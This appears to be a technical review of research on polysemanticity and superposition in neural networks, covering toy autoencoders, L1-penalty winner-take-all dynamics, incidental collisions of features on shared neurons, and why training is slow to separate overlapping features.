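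Jermyn and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty on the activations, the more usual way to encourage sparse activity. The best decoder trained with the penalty was about as monosemantic as the one with a negative starting bias, whose loss was comparable or slightly lower. Unlike the starting bias, the penalty changes the loss so that solutions with fewer active neurons score better. Lecomte and colleagues later found that an L1 penalty can also keep two features on one neuron.

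### When the losses are not equal

The re-projector behaved much like the decoder. With a negative starting bias, it learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature, even though its output had only 64 numbers and no separate entry for each feature.

On the absolute-value task, higher learning rates again gave more monosemantic neurons, but here the more monosemantic solutions also had lower loss. Computing |x| from ReLUs takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, and these networks had 2,048 neurons, or four per feature. Several networks still ended up largely polysemantic, even with biases that started at −1, so training stopped at measurably worse solutions than the same network could reach. Jermyn and colleagues needed either a high learning rate or slower bias decay to avoid this. They think the task takes longer to learn, so the biases pass through the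 useful range too soon.

The loss function can also favor a neuron that responds to more than one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four equally likely features, A to D, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature determines a different next word, and the network has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the word correctly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three words. If it fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two.

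Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. The monosemantic neuron has a cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, and the polysemantic one has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. With squared error on the same probabilities, both have a loss of exactly 1/2. The equal losses in the decoder may therefore be partly due to squared error.

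This example has fewer neurons than features but involves no superposition. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They gave up on making language models fully monosemantic by changing their architecture.

### More neurons still help

The decoder experiments also provide evidence for the capacity account. Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of neurons and trained networks of each size with biases that started either near zero or near −1. Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic neurons. The loss fell as they added neurons up to 512, one per feature, and fell very little after that.

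The difference in loss between the two starts also depended on the number of neurons. With 16 to 128 neurons, the losses were indistinguishable. With 256 to 512, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and above 512 they did slightly better. Jermyn and colleagues take this as a hint that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons, though they hold this view weakly too. This view is compatible with the learning-rate results if the advantage of monosemantic neurons above 512 is real but too small to determine which kind of network training produces.

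The compressed input also affected the results, most clearly when features became more common. Monosemantic neurons were most numerous at about p = 1/32. Once the average number of active features reached twice the number of inputs, almost none were left, although the network still had 1,024 neurons. With that many features active, the 64 input values no longer determine which ones they are. The toy autoencoder showed the opposite trend because it learned its own compression: common features got their own neurons, and rare ones shared.

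Because of that compression, the decoder can't show whether a network would mix features that arrive separately.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with no compression at the input. The network reads a list of true or false values, arranged in groups of four called clauses, and has to report whether at least one clause is entirely true. Each clause counts as a feature. The main example has 32 inputs, eight clauses and eight hidden neurons.

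Eight neurons are enough to solve this task perfectly. True inputs range from 3 to 3.5 and false inputs from 0 to 0.5, so a neuron with weight 1 on the four inputs of its clause receives at least 12 when the clause is true and at most 11 when it isn't. With a bias of −11, it fires only for a true clause. Training did not find this solution, and the network reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

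Kong and colleagues then split each neuron in two, dividing its inputs so that the halves had none in common. They pruned the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split kept each clause's inputs together, and was 88.7% when the split was random.

They calculate that splitting neurons in two at random should cut the number of clause pairs that share a neuron by a factor of about 128. But with eight neurons split at random, about 43% of clauses should end up with no neuron that receives all four of their inputs, which probably explains much of the gap between the two kinds of split.

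Kong and colleagues measured interference by adding up the feature capacities in networks that started with eight neurons. If every clause had its own direction, the total would equal the number of clauses.

| Clauses | Before splitting | Split by clause | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| 8 | 3.94 | 6.98 | 6.85 |
| 32 | 7.70 | 16.87 | 13.80 |

Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to relieving a shortage of neurons. That fits the bottom row, where the original network used nearly all of its eight dimensions, but it fits the top row poorly, where three clauses had eight neurons available and still overlapped, with a total capacity below 2. The figures are averages over five runs with fairly short training, and longer training might have separated the clauses further. On this evidence, though, a network can mix features that arrive separately even when it has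 neurons to spare.

On image classification, the benefit of splitting did depend on how scarce neurons were. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, splitting raised the accuracy of a four-neuron classifier from 32.7% to about 51%. With 128 neurons, the gain was only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Kong and colleagues also tested a version in which the pieces of a neuron could share inputs. With four neurons, it did just as well, at 51.0%. With 32 neurons, it reached 76.0%, compared with 76.4% for the unsplit network and 77.1% for the version with separate inputs. Almost any extra neurons help when there are very few, but how the inputs are divided also matters when there are more.

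*Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) had found that image classifiers improve when the same number of weights is spread over more neurons by removing connections at random. It measured performance but not interference. Jermyn and colleagues tried random connections in their decoder, hoping to reduce the computation that extra neurons require, but the loss rose sharply even when they removed only a modest fraction of the connections. The compressed input may be the cause. Each feature is spread over all 64 numbers, so for a neuron connected to only 16 of them, the typical overlap between features is 1/4 instead of 1/8.

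Choosing the connections during training seems to work better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each step. They began with dense networks and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones predicted text better and used fewer connections for each of a set of simple tasks. Some, but not all, of the neurons the researchers examined were monosemantic across the whole training distribution.

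## 2023: features that land on the same neuron by chance

A network starts training with random weights, so each feature gets a slightly stronger response from some neurons than from others. Gradient descent amplifies the difference until only one or a few neurons represent the feature. If the same neuron happens to respond most strongly to two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, it may end up representing both. *Incidental polysemanticity* calculates how often this should happen in a small network with plenty of neurons. The expected number of shared neurons falls to about one only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

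### Three forces on each feature

The model is the toy autoencoder without biases, y = ReLU(WᵀWx), with at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n). Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. If that is feature i, the hidden activation h is w_i. The coordinate w_ik is therefore both neuron k's weight on feature i and its activation when feature i is present.

The readout of feature i is then ‖w_i‖², which should be 1. The readout of any other feature j is ReLU(w_i · w_j), which should be 0. Lecomte and colleagues add an L1 penalty of strength λ on the activations, so the loss is

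L = Σ_i [ (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j)² + λ‖w_i‖₁ ]

where ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of w_i. Apart from constant factors, gradient descent changes w_i at the rate

(1 − ‖w_i‖²) w_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j) w_j − λ sign(w_i)

Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces:

- Feature benefit lengthens w_i until its length is 1.
- Interference pushes w_i away from any other direction less than 90 degrees from it.
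- Regularization moves every nonzero weight toward zero at the same speed, λ, however large or small the weight is.

The reconstruction is perfect if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive overlap, so two features that share a neuron, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (−1, 0), are reconstructed as well as two features on separate neurons. The penalty is also the same, because each direction has an L1 norm of 1 in both arrangements. This equivalence assumes that the two features are never active together, which a reader of the post questioned straight away.

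Tying the encoder to the decoder probably matters less. Lecomte and colleagues argue that separate encoding and decoding weights would reinforce each other until they were almost identical, as long as they started small or training included some weight decay.

### Why a single neuron ends up with the feature

Leaving interference aside for the moment, a nonzero weight changes in absolute value at the rate

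(1 − ‖w_i‖²)|w_ik| − λ = (1 − ‖w_i‖²)(|w_ik| − θ)

where θ = λ/(1 − ‖w_i‖²). The benefit is proportional to the size of the weight, while the penalty is the same for all weights. Weights above the threshold θ therefore grow, and weights below it shrink to zero and stay there.

If a feature has weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on three neurons and λ is 0.1, its squared length is 0.83 and θ is 0.1/(1 − 0.83), or about 0.59. Only the first weight is above θ, so it grows and the other two shrink. Once the other two reach zero, the first settles at about 0.95, where the benefit and the penalty cancel.

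The difference between any two nonzero weights grows at a rate proportional to its size, so their order never changes. The dynamic is winner-take-all, and the weight that starts largest is the last one left.

The threshold also moves as training goes on. After a short initial adjustment, the length of w_i changes only slowly, which means that the benefit and the penalty nearly balance along w_i:

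1 − ‖w_i‖² ≈ λ‖w_i‖₁ / ‖w_i‖²

Putting this into the formula for θ gives θ ≈ ‖w_i‖²/‖w_i‖₁, and λ cancels. The threshold is then an average of the weights' sizes, with larger weights counting for more. Unless all the remaining weights are equal, some lie below this average and shrink. As they vanish, the average rises and the next smallest weights fall below it. Even two equal weights would not last, because the slightest difference between them would grow.

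Although λ doesn't affect where the threshold is, it sets how fast all this happens. Let m′ be the number of neurons that still have a nonzero weight on the feature. Each of them loses λ per unit of time to the penalty, and with the length close to 1, the L1 norm changes at a rate of about

−λ(m′ − ‖w_i‖₁²)

If the remaining weights vary in size by a typical amount, m′ is larger than ‖w_i‖₁² by a roughly constant factor. The L1 norm then falls at a rate proportional to λ‖w_i‖₁², so it decreases as 1/(λt) with training time t. Lecomte and colleagues prove this under reasonable assumptions about the starting weights.

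A direction of length 1 with m′ equal weights has an L1 norm of √m′, so the number of neurons in use falls roughly as 1/(λt)². If the constant factors are 1, about 100 neurons are left at t = 0.1/λ, four at t = 0.5/λ and one at t = 1/λ. To check the prediction, the researchers simulated 100,000 neurons with λ = 0.00001 and interference switched off. For these values, the formula predicts that the decline starts at about 300 units of time and ends at about 100,000, with each unit roughly equal to one training step.

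A larger λ shortens the process, but if it puts the threshold above all the starting weights, which are about 1/√m in size, every weight shrinks and the network learns nothing.

### Benign and malign collisions

Interference has little influence on this race at first. Each direction starts out spread over all m neurons, and two random directions of length 1 overlap by only about 1/√m. A positive overlap, considered on its own, also shrinks by a factor of about seven in one unit of time, while the race takes about 1/λ units, which is usually far longer. Early interference also acts on all the neurons together, so it shouldn't much affect which of them ends up with the feature.

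Once features have dropped most of their neurons, two features i and j may share only one neuron, k. Their overlap is then w_ik w_jk, and the outcome depends on the signs of the two weights.

If the two features have opposite signs on the neuron, their overlap is negative, so the ReLU sets the false readout to zero and there is no interference force. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision. Both features can stay on the neuron as an antipodal pair.

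If the signs are the same, each feature produces a false readout of the other. This is a malign collision, and it shrinks both weights. The size of w_ik falls at a rate of |w_ik|w_jk² and the size of w_jk at a rate of w_ik²|w_jk|, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the rates are 0.096 and 0.144. One or both weights soon reach zero. A feature that loses its weight on the neuron must rely on one of its other neurons.

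The penalty also makes a benign collision hard to undo. In the earlier example, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (−1, 0), and the second neuron is empty. Without the penalty, w₂ could turn gradually from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the loss would stay at zero throughout because the overlap never becomes positive. With the penalty, the halfway point (−0.71, 0.71) has an L1 norm of 1.41, compared with 1 at either end. Any small step off the shared neuron therefore raises the loss, even though the empty neuron would be equally good. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes this kind of polysemanticity as a "stable attractor", which fits the behavior of this model.

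### Counting the shared neurons

By symmetry, the neuron with the largest weight on one feature is also the one with the largest weight on another with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions should have opposite signs. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives:

| Neurons | Shared neurons | Features that share | Empty neurons |
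|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 32 | 784 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 8 | 3,844 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 2 | 16,129 |

With one neuron per feature, half of the features should share even though a quarter of the neurons are empty.

Lecomte and colleagues trained models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. As predicted, the number of polysemantic neurons fell in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, and the predicted constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Every weight ended up at zero or close to 1 or −1, so there was little doubt about which features shared a neuron.

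It is a bit surprising that the constant holds with only 256 neurons, because at that width about 8% of neurons should start out with the largest weight for three or more features, and counting pairs doesn't handle these cases properly. But another way of counting gives the same answer. Each neuron has two places for a feature, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, so 256 neurons have 512 places. A malign collision forces a feature out of one place and into another. If the features end up in a random half of the places, the chance that both places on a given neuron are occupied is close to 1/4, which again gives 64 shared neurons.

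Lecomte and colleagues have strong results for the race among neurons without interference, but only informal arguments for all three forces together. In particular, they cannot yet predict how often the largest starting weight stays largest after a series of malign collisions. The theory's agreement with the experiments suggests that these complications don't change the count much, at least for 256 features.

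The n² in the formula comes from the number of pairs, as in the birthday problem, where a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. A network with 10,000 features would need about 25 million neurons for the expected number of shared neurons to fall to one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes the same scale in a proof about sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activations into interpretable features. The proof requires at least n² neurons so that, with high probability, every feature starts with a neuron whose random weights match it much better than any other feature.

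But n² neurons are necessary only to prevent almost all sharing. Incidental polysemanticity becomes uncommon with far fewer, because the expected fraction of features that share a neuron is n/(2m), which depends only on the number of neurons per feature. With ten neurons per feature, it's 5%, whether the network has a hundred features or a million.

### Is the L1 penalty necessary?

The same reader asked why the model needed an L1 penalty. If two features never occur together, a benign collision doesn't increase the loss with or without the penalty, so the reader asked what would separate them if it were removed. The reader expected even more polysemanticity without the penalty, with every neuron responding to many features.

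Lecomte and colleagues agreed that without the penalty, every neuron would respond to every feature. But rotating all the directions together would then leave the loss unchanged, so the layer would have no privileged basis. They thought it made more sense to look at the angles between the directions, which are all at least 90 degrees at zero loss. They were unsure whether to call such a solution polysemantic. The penalty breaks the symmetry because a direction along one axis has a smaller L1 norm than one of the same length spread over several. The reader accepted this explanation.

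The penalty probably affects the angles as well. At zero loss, all n directions have length 1 and no overlap is positive. The squared length of their sum is n plus the overlaps of every feature with every other. This can't be negative, so a feature's overlaps with all the others add up to at least −1 on average. Spread evenly over the other 255 features, a total of −1 is only about −0.004 per pair. In an antipodal pair, the whole total comes from a single overlap of −1.

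In a layer of 256 neurons, random directions start with overlaps of around ±0.06, and without the penalty nothing would push such a pair to become antipodal. The directions would probably end up almost at right angles. Every neuron would be polysemantic, but there would be very little superposition in the geometric sense. With the penalty, most used neurons carry one feature, but some pairs of features overlap completely. In this model, the penalty seems to cause the superposition as well as make the neurons worth looking at.

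This is compatible with Jermyn and colleagues' finding that an L1 penalty can make neurons more monosemantic. The penalty makes each feature use fewer neurons, which removes most features from any given neuron but does not limit a neuron to one feature. With 256 features and 256 neurons, every neuron would respond to all 256 features without the penalty. With the penalty, the count predicts 128 neurons with one feature, 64 with two and 64 with none. That looks like a success compared with using no penalty, but not compared with having one neuron per feature.

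Benign collisions in the toy autoencoder rely on the sign of a neuron's activation to tell two features apart. This can't happen in Jermyn and colleagues' network, because the ReLU on its hidden layer prevents negative activations. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that sharing a neuron could also be harmless if the two features never occur in the same context, because the rest of the network could then use the context to determine which one is present. They sketch a toy model of this, but their main experiments don't test it.

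They also acknowledge that L1 regularization is not very common in practice and is not the main reason modern networks have privileged bases. Activation functions and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations, might produce a similar winner-take-all dynamic. If they don't, the n²/(4m) count will have little relevance to most real networks.

### Noise as a second cause

In the published version of the work, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues identify neural noise as another cause. As with the penalty, random starting weights first put several features on one neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap.

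Noise can encourage sparse activity without an explicit penalty. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training networks to handle random noise in effect adds three terms to the loss. The resulting neurons fire sparsely and specialize in the features of the data that vary most.

In the toy autoencoder, noise can make the neuron axes special, depending on its distribution. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron can't, because its distribution is the same after any rotation. But suppose training randomly adds either σ or −σ to each neuron's activation. For a feature on a single neuron, this shifts the readout before the ReLU by exactly σ, up or down. For a feature spread over many neurons, the total shift is the sum of many small ones, so its distribution is close to a bell curve. The variance is the same in both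 cases, but the average size of the shift is σ in the first and only about 0.8σ in the second.

This difference affects the loss when two directions have a slightly negative overlap, −a. If only one of the features is active, the readout of the other before the ReLU is −a plus the noise. When the noise is positive, the overlap cancels a little of it. The average squared error comes to about

σ²/2 − a × (average size of the shift)

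The loss is therefore slightly lower when features are on single neurons. Heavy-tailed noise, which is usually small but occasionally very large, has the opposite effect, because its average size on a single neuron is less than 0.8σ.

Once each feature is on a single neuron, noise of ±σ makes sharing neurons slightly better than using separate ones, where the two would otherwise tie. When a feature is active, the readout of a feature on a different neuron is wrong by σ half the time. The readout of a feature stored with the opposite sign on the same neuron is −1 ± σ before the ReLU, which sets it to zero as long as σ is below 1. With 256 features, pairing them all up would remove only about 0.4% of the error due to noise.

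In their survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that Lecomte and colleagues establish the mechanism in stylized settings and show it in trained models. Lecomte and colleagues leave open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental, and whether one can tell from the final weights alone.

*Motivation*, a blog post, tried to test the account in deeper networks with spare neurons. It trained five-layer networks on eight features, with 12 neurons in each hidden layer, and compared an L1 penalty on the weights with an L2 penalty, which penalizes their squares. It then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 directions on each network's activations and measured how much the directions overlapped. Over ten random seeds, the average absolute cosine between directions was 0.295 with L1 and 0.263 with L2, and an interference score that gives more weight to important features was 18% lower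 with L2.

The post presents this as support for the winner-take-all explanation, but the evidence is weak. The headline comparison also replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function. Only one pair of settings differed in the penalty alone. Both used heavy-tailed noise, and the interference score fell from 9.11 to 8.35, or 8%. The baseline score had a standard deviation of 1.45 between seeds, so this drop could easily be due to chance. So could the rise from 8.70 to 9.11 when heavy-tailed noise replaced ±0.1 noise.

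The measure is also doubtful. Random directions in 12 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.24, and all eight settings scored higher, from 0.249 to 0.306. The measurements are of the sparse autoencoder's directions, which may be weak evidence of how the original network stored its eight features.

### Separating a pair after training

If two features share a neuron because of chance at the start of training, a small change to the weights might separate them. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating the neuron, halving both copies' outgoing weights so that later layers receive the same signal, and adding a little noise to the incoming weights. Further training might then leave each copy with one feature.

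In their own toy model, this should work about half the time. Because the encoding and decoding weights are tied, both must be multiplied by 0.71, which gives the two features the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71) on the two copies. The race for the largest weight then starts again, and the added noise determines which copy each feature keeps. If the noise is independent for the two features, they end up on the same copy half the time, in which case the procedure has to be repeated. Kong and colleagues avoided this problem in their later experiments by dividing a neuron's inputs between the two halves.

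The toy model wouldn't need extra neurons for this. When m is at least n, each shared neuron leaves at least one other neuron empty, which could serve as the copy.

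## 2023 to 2026: why training is slow to separate overlapping features

The chance account relies on data in which no two features appear together. The reader who asked about the L1 penalty in *Incidental polysemanticity* objected to this too. If each feature appeared independently, some inputs would contain both of the features on a shared neuron. The network would get those inputs wrong, so training should separate the two features. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, and "probably to zero" if features were common enough and training lasted long enough.

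Victor Lecomte agreed that the result depends on this assumption but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. Lecomte therefore expected the winner-take-all dynamic to decide the outcome most of the time. The reader found this plausible but wanted the model to have a setting for how often features co-occur. Neither calculated how strong the pull would be, but it can be calculated from the toy loss in a few lines.

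### The cost of an overlap

This example uses the toy autoencoder without biases and the same two independent on/off features as in the one-dimension comparison. The features are equally important, and their directions have length 1.

Suppose the directions have a positive overlap c. When one feature is on, the other has a false readout of c, which adds c² to the loss. When both are on, each readout is 1 + c, which adds 2c². Exactly one feature is on with probability 2p(1 − p), and both are on with probability p², so the expected loss is

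2p(1 − p)c² + 2p²c² = 2pc²

If the overlap is −c instead, the ReLU sets the false readout to zero, and the network makes an error only when both features are on. Each readout is then 1 − c, and the expected loss is

2p²c²

With p = 0.01 and c = 0.3, the positive overlap adds 0.0018 to the loss and the negative one adds 0.000018. About one input in fifty produces a gradient that reduces the positive overlap, compared with one in ten thousand for the negative overlap.

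### How long an antipodal pair lasts

Now give the layer a free second dimension and let one member of an antipodal pair turn into it:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−cos θ, sin θ)

At θ = 0 the features are an antipodal pair, and at θ = 90° each has its own dimension. Their overlap is −cos θ, so the expected loss is 2p²cos²θ, which falls steadily from 2p² to zero as θ increases to 90°. The antipodal pair is therefore not a true minimum, and training can separate the features.

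The question is how long this takes. If w₁ stays fixed and w₂ keeps its length, plain gradient descent changes the tilt at the rate

dθ/dt = 4p² sin θ cos θ

where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. A small tilt therefore grows exponentially, at a rate of 4p².

Training learns a new feature faster than it separates the pair if nothing interferes with the new feature. If the new feature's direction has length ℓ, its expected loss is p(1 − ℓ²)², and its length grows at the rate 4pℓ(1 − ℓ²). While the length is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 4p, which is 1/p times as fast as the tilt. At p = 0.01, separating the pair is 100 times slower than learning a feature.

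The table compares how long w₂ takes to turn from a tilt of 1 degree to 45 degrees with how long a new direction takes to grow from a length of 0.017 to 0.71. Both processes follow the same curve, but at different speeds.

| Probability p | Time to learn a new feature | Time to separate the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

At p = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, learning the new feature takes about 10,000 steps and separating the pair takes about a million. If training stops once the loss looks flat, the pair will probably still overlap.

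The exact ratio depends on the assumptions. If both directions can turn, the pair separates twice as fast. If features take any value between 0 and 1, it separates more slowly. When both features are active, the weaker feature's readout is negative before the ReLU and stays negative after a slight tilt, so only the stronger feature's readout contributes to the gradient that separates the pair. At p = 0.01, separation is then 400 times slower than learning. Optimizers that enlarge small gradients, such as Adam, might narrow the gap.

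For two features with different frequencies p₁ and p₂, the tilt grows at a rate of 4p₁p₂, while the network learns feature 2 at a rate of 4p₂, which is faster by a factor of 1/p₁. A rare feature therefore separates from a common one fairly quickly compared with how long the network took to learn it, but two rare features separate very slowly.

If the features never co-occur, as in Lecomte and colleagues' data, there is no pull at all.

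This calculation may help explain why far more features still overlapped at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.05 in the unfinished training run in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. At the lower probability, separating an antipodal pair should take 25 times as long, but learning a feature only five times as long.

### What can hold a pair in place

An exactly antipodal pair needs a small perturbation before it can separate, because the gradient that would separate the two features is zero at θ = 0. *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods* (2022) proves a related result for a different autoencoder with tied weights: gradient flow never takes linearly dependent feature directions out of the subspace they span.

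In the toy autoencoder, the gradient on each feature direction is a weighted sum of the directions already in the layer. If no feature uses a dimension, training will therefore not move any feature into it. Random sampling of the training data doesn't change this, because the gradient has this form for every input. Random starting weights almost never leave a dimension empty, but an L1 penalty can empty one later by driving weights to zero.

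The L1 penalty also pushes back against small tilts. Suppose w₂ starts on the shared neuron and turns toward an empty one by a small angle θ, in radians. This increases its L1 norm by about θ, which adds pλθ to the average penalty and takes only about 2p²θ² off the reconstruction loss. For any tilt smaller than

λ/(4p)

the penalty wins and turns w₂ back. With p = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, this threshold is 0.025 radians, or about 1.4 degrees. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, then, an antipodal pair on one neuron would remain a local minimum even if its features sometimes occurred together. More training would not necessarily separate them, contrary to the reader's prediction.

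This supports Lecomte's answer, but only for networks with such a penalty. It also doesn't predict how many pairs would form if features co-occurred from the start of training. Finding that out would require the experiment the reader asked for.

### Plateaus at polygons

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Training slows down near critical points, whether or not they are minima. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies the critical points of the toy autoencoder with two dimensions. Each input contains exactly one feature, with a strength between 0 and 1, so the loss has an exact formula.

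They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, provided there are enough features. Each corner is the direction of a stored feature, and the model drops the others. For six features, the losses are:

| Arrangement | Stored features | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon, outputting the average value of the sixth feature | 5 | 0.062 |
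| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 |

Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that the loss of toy models often stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly. Chen and colleagues found that the flat stretches occur at the loss values of these critical points. They trained models with six features on 1,000 examples, starting from a slightly disturbed square or from more varied weights. In one observed sequence, a model went from a square to a pentagon and then learned to output the sixth feature's average.

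They never saw a model go from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss. They think the transition may be possible but very unlikely at any given training step.

A shortage of data doesn't seem to be the reason. Chen and colleagues also sampled weights directly from the Bayesian posterior, which gives more probability to weights that better fit the data and a prior assumption, instead of following a training path. Pentagons were more common than hexagons with fewer than about 600 examples, and less common with more than about 700. The training runs had 1,000 examples, which was already enough for hexagons to be more common in the posterior.

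In small samples, the posterior gives more probability to pentagons than to hexagons because pentagons have a lower local learning coefficient (7 versus 8.5). This coefficient measures complexity, and it is lower when more of the nearby weights fit about equally well. The pentagon's is lower partly because the weights of its dropped feature are fairly free to vary. In training, too, models usually moved from arrangements with high loss and low complexity to ones with lower loss and higher complexity.

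This is a reason to be careful with maps of what trained models do at different levels of sparsity. Shi and colleagues point out that the maps by Elhage and colleagues show the solutions that training reached, which are not necessarily the best ones.

### When features occur together

Neubauer and Assis repeated these experiments with features that sometimes co-occur. They again used six features and two dimensions, but each feature was either on or off, with at least one on in every input. At each of ten sparsity levels, they trained 200 models starting from noisy squares and 200 starting from the best hexagon for features that never co-occur.

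In that hexagon, every direction has length √2 and every bias is −1. When a feature is on, its readout is 2 − 1 = 1 and its neighbors' readouts are 1 − 1 = 0. The other three readouts are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0. Two dimensions are therefore enough to reproduce all six single-feature inputs perfectly.

When additional features were on less than about 4% of the time, hexagons were still the best solutions, but models that started from squares rarely reached them. They often left one or more features with very short directions and large negative biases. The readout of such a feature is always negative before the ReLU, so no gradient gets through and the model can't learn the feature. These stuck features seem to be the main reason these models had a higher average loss.

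In a few extra runs, a learning rate ten times higher made hexagons more common. Jermyn and colleagues also found better-organized solutions at higher learning rates, although their networks were quite different and the losses in their work were mostly equal.

The best shape changed as features co-occurred more often, and when additional features were on about 19% of the time, the models with the lowest loss were squares. Some models that started as hexagons became squares. Squares tended to stay squares, including in the run with the highest loss, and Neubauer and Assis call the square solution "sticky".

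At the highest level of co-occurrence, about 57%, one model whose features started as a hexagon was slow to adjust its biases and reach a lower loss. Others ended as squares with a loss of about 0.25, compared with about 0.15 for the best models. Frequent co-occurrence therefore creates pressure to rearrange features, but training doesn't reliably find the best arrangement. Neubauer and Assis describe their project as incomplete, and several of these details come from individual runs.

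### Polygons in a wider layer

All of these models have six features and only two dimensions, so we can't tell from them whether training separates features when there is room. But the polygons remain critical points in wider layers. If we add four empty dimensions to a hexagon, the gradient on each direction is still the same weighted sum of the existing directions, so it is still zero. A layer with a dimension for every feature can therefore have a critical point where all six features lie in one plane.

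In the wider layer, however, the hexagon in Chen and colleagues' table is no longer a minimum. Tilting alternate directions up and down out of the plane lowers the loss by reducing the positive overlap between neighbors. The loss falls even when each input contains only one feature, because positive overlap still causes false readouts.

The square consists of two antipodal pairs at right angles, so it has no positive overlaps. With one feature per input, the model already reproduces all four stored features perfectly. The loss could still fall if the model learned the two missing features in the empty dimensions, but nothing would separate the pairs. If features sometimes occurred together, the pairs would separate at the slow rate calculated above.

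The experiments with two dimensions make it more plausible that training lingers at arrangements it could improve on. They don't measure how long it would linger at such arrangements in a layer with spare dimensions, where there are more ways to leave them.

### Faster learning with overlapping features

Overlap between features can also speed up training for a time. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a different group, Chen, Chen and colleagues, trained networks called students to copy a fixed function called the teacher, and compared students with and without superposition. The inputs had 1,024 features, with one active on average. The frequency of feature i was proportional to i^(−a), and the teacher multiplied each feature by i^(−b), so later features were both rarer and less important.

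The student without superposition was linear and had a dimension for every feature. The other student compressed the features into K numbers (K < 1,024) with a fixed random projection. It multiplied these numbers by a trained K × K weight matrix, expanded the result back to 1,024 outputs, and applied a bias and a ReLU.

Without superposition, the student learned each feature at a rate proportional to its frequency, as in the earlier calculation. With a = 1.1, the most common feature is about 2,000 times as frequent as the rarest, so the rarest takes about 2,000 times as long to learn. In the middle of training, the loss falls as t^(−α), where

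α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

This exponent is only 0.09 when a = 1.1 and b = 0, so training ten times as long reduces the loss by about 19%.

With superposition, the exponent α was close to 1 for all the values of a, b and K in the study, so training ten times as long reduces the loss by about 90% while the power law holds. The random projection mixes common and rare features, so the student learns them all at a similar pace. Without superposition, the student had learned only about 400 of the 1,024 features at time 1,000.

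The advantage is temporary because the compressed student eventually reaches a loss it can't reduce, while the student with enough dimensions can keep improving toward zero. It is also hard to tell how much of the speedup comes from overlap alone, because only the compressed student had a bias and a ReLU. In a simplified linear analysis, mixing explains why features are learned at similar rates, but the exponent of 1 appears only with the bias and the ReLU. Shi and colleagues describe the power law as derived from the superposition bottleneck, but they found the exponent under superposition by experiment and leave its origin an open question.

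The projection is also fixed, so training can't change how much the student's features overlap. The experiment therefore doesn't show that faster learning would lead a network with spare dimensions to superpose features. But if a network started with overlapping features, the overlap might do little harm until late in training, when most of the remaining loss comes from interference.

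## 2025 to 2026: correlated features and weight decay

The calculations so far assume independent features, where the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the other. Under that assumption, interference is always harmful when an input contains both features of an overlapping pair. But many real features are correlated. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, so interference from one word can improve the readout of the other. Together with weight decay, this can make it worthwhile for a network to overlap two features even if it has a free dimension for each.

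### Two features that always occur together

Suppose two features are always on together or off together, and the toy autoencoder has two dimensions and no biases. Separate directions, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), reproduce both features exactly. The total squared weight, ‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖², is 2.

The network could instead store both features along one direction, with w₁ = w₂ = (1/√2, 0). When both features are on, h = (√2, 0), and each readout is 1/√2 × √2 = 1. Half of each readout comes from the feature itself and half is interference from the other feature. The output is again exact, but the total squared weight is only 1.

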